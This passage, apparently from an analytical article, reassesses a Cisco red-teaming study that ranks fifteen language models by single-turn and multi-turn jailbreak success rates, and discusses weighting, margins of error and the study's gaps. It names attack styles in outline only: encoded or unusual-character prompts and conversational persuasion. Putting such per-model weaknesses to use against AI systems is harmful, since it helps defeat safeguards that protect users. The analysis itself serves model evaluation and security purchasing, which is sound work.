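Nova 2 Lite has the opposite pattern. Its rank looks stable over the main range of weights, at eighth to tenth, but is extremely unstable when any weight is allowed. The instability comes entirely from weights that represent buyers who care almost exclusively about one kind of attack. For example, a company that lets each user send only one message should rate this model differently from a company whose attackers all work patiently over many messages.

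Changing the ranking rule affects the split between groups of models much less than the order within them. The five Claude and four GPT models all have single-turn rates below 10% and multi-turn rates below 25%. Both versions of Grok, Gemini 3 Pro, Nova Lite and Nova Micro have single-turn rates above 18% and multi-turn rates above 28%. Every model in the first group is therefore lower on both rates than every model in the second, and ranks as safer however the two rates are weighted. Only Nova 2 Lite can move between the groups.

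Sampling error hardly weakens this result. The closest comparison is on multi-turn attacks, where GPT-5.4 leads Nova Lite by 4.2 points, less than the margin of error of 5.7. But GPT-5.4 also leads by 61 points on single-turn attacks, so giving those even 5% of the weight makes its overall lead clear.

Grok's two configurations also have a clear order. Turning on reasoning lowers the single-turn rate by 10 points and the multi-turn rate by 45, both far more than the margins of error. At equal weights, this setting changes the average by 27.5 points, almost twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite. A rating labeled only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would omit the reasoning setting, which affects the score more than most choices of weight could.

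The margins of error may be too narrow, because Cisco ran about five attacks in each conversation and those attacks may tend to succeed or fail together. If their results had a correlation of 0.3, the multi-turn margins would grow by nearly half. GPT-5.4 Nano's lead over GPT-5.4 would then no longer be clear, but the large gaps around Nova 2 Lite would remain clear. Comparing models prompt by prompt could narrow the margins again, since all fifteen faced the same prompt banks.

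Attack success rates are much noisier for individual kinds of prompt than for the whole set. Conley and Chang suggest holding a new release for review if its attack success rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful kinds of single-turn prompt. They chose 3 points to exceed the largest single-turn margin of error for any model, 2.11 points, but that margin is for all 2,006 prompts. Cisco's leaderboard lists more than 50 kinds, so an even split would give each kind about 40 prompts or fewer. The most successful kind works 37.5% of the time across the fifteen models. With 40 prompts, a rate like that has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the proposed threshold would often hold a release because of noise.

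### Limits of the data

Neither of the study's two components covers indirect prompt injection. Its single-turn prompts fall under jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. These rankings therefore don't help a company choose a model to read its email. A third test could also end the top nine models' dominance over the bottom five. This would happen if even one model in the lower group did better on injection than one in the upper group, which is plausible because Google's newer Gemini models do well on Gray Swan's injection test, though Gemini 3 Pro might not.

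All the attacks come from one vendor. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and made some topics harder than others to stress safeguards. A different mix of prompts could change the single-turn rates a lot. Many of the single-turn prompts also disguise the request with encodings or unusual characters, while the multi-turn attacks rely on conversational strategies. The low multi-turn rate for Nova 2 Lite therefore doesn't show that longer conversations make it safer. It may cope better with persuasion than with disguised text.

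Cisco also sells a product that protects AI systems from attack, and the study recommends adding protections outside the model. Cisco therefore has a commercial reason to make all the models look vulnerable, but no obvious reason to favor Claude over Gemini.

Conley and Chang took the labels for success and failure from Cisco's existing process and didn't recheck them. Errors that affect one kind of attack more than the other would act like a change in the weights. At equal weights, shrinking the measured single-turn gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite by 2.3% would reverse their order. Only a far larger error would put Nova 2 Lite behind Grok with reasoning.

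The tests covered models without added guardrails. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the base model sets the floor for a finished product. But guardrails could help some models more than others. A filter that catches disguised text might remove much of Nova 2 Lite's single-turn weakness but do little for Gemini 3 Pro, whose main problem is long conversations. A buyer who plans to add such a filter should test it together with each model, because the ranking may change.

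The study's most serious gap is its lack of data on harm. An attack that gets a model to swear counts as much as one that gets it to help with violence. Single-turn attacks seeking profanity succeed 26.5% of the time, one of the highest rates for any kind of content. Multi-turn success rates vary even more by topic. Across all fifteen models, 61% of attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of those about bomb threats. Two models with the same overall rate could therefore fail on very different topics.

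A buyer can't fix this by giving the dangerous topics more weight, because each model faced only about five multi-turn attacks on each topic. One more successful attack would raise a model's attack success rate on that topic by about 20 percentage points.
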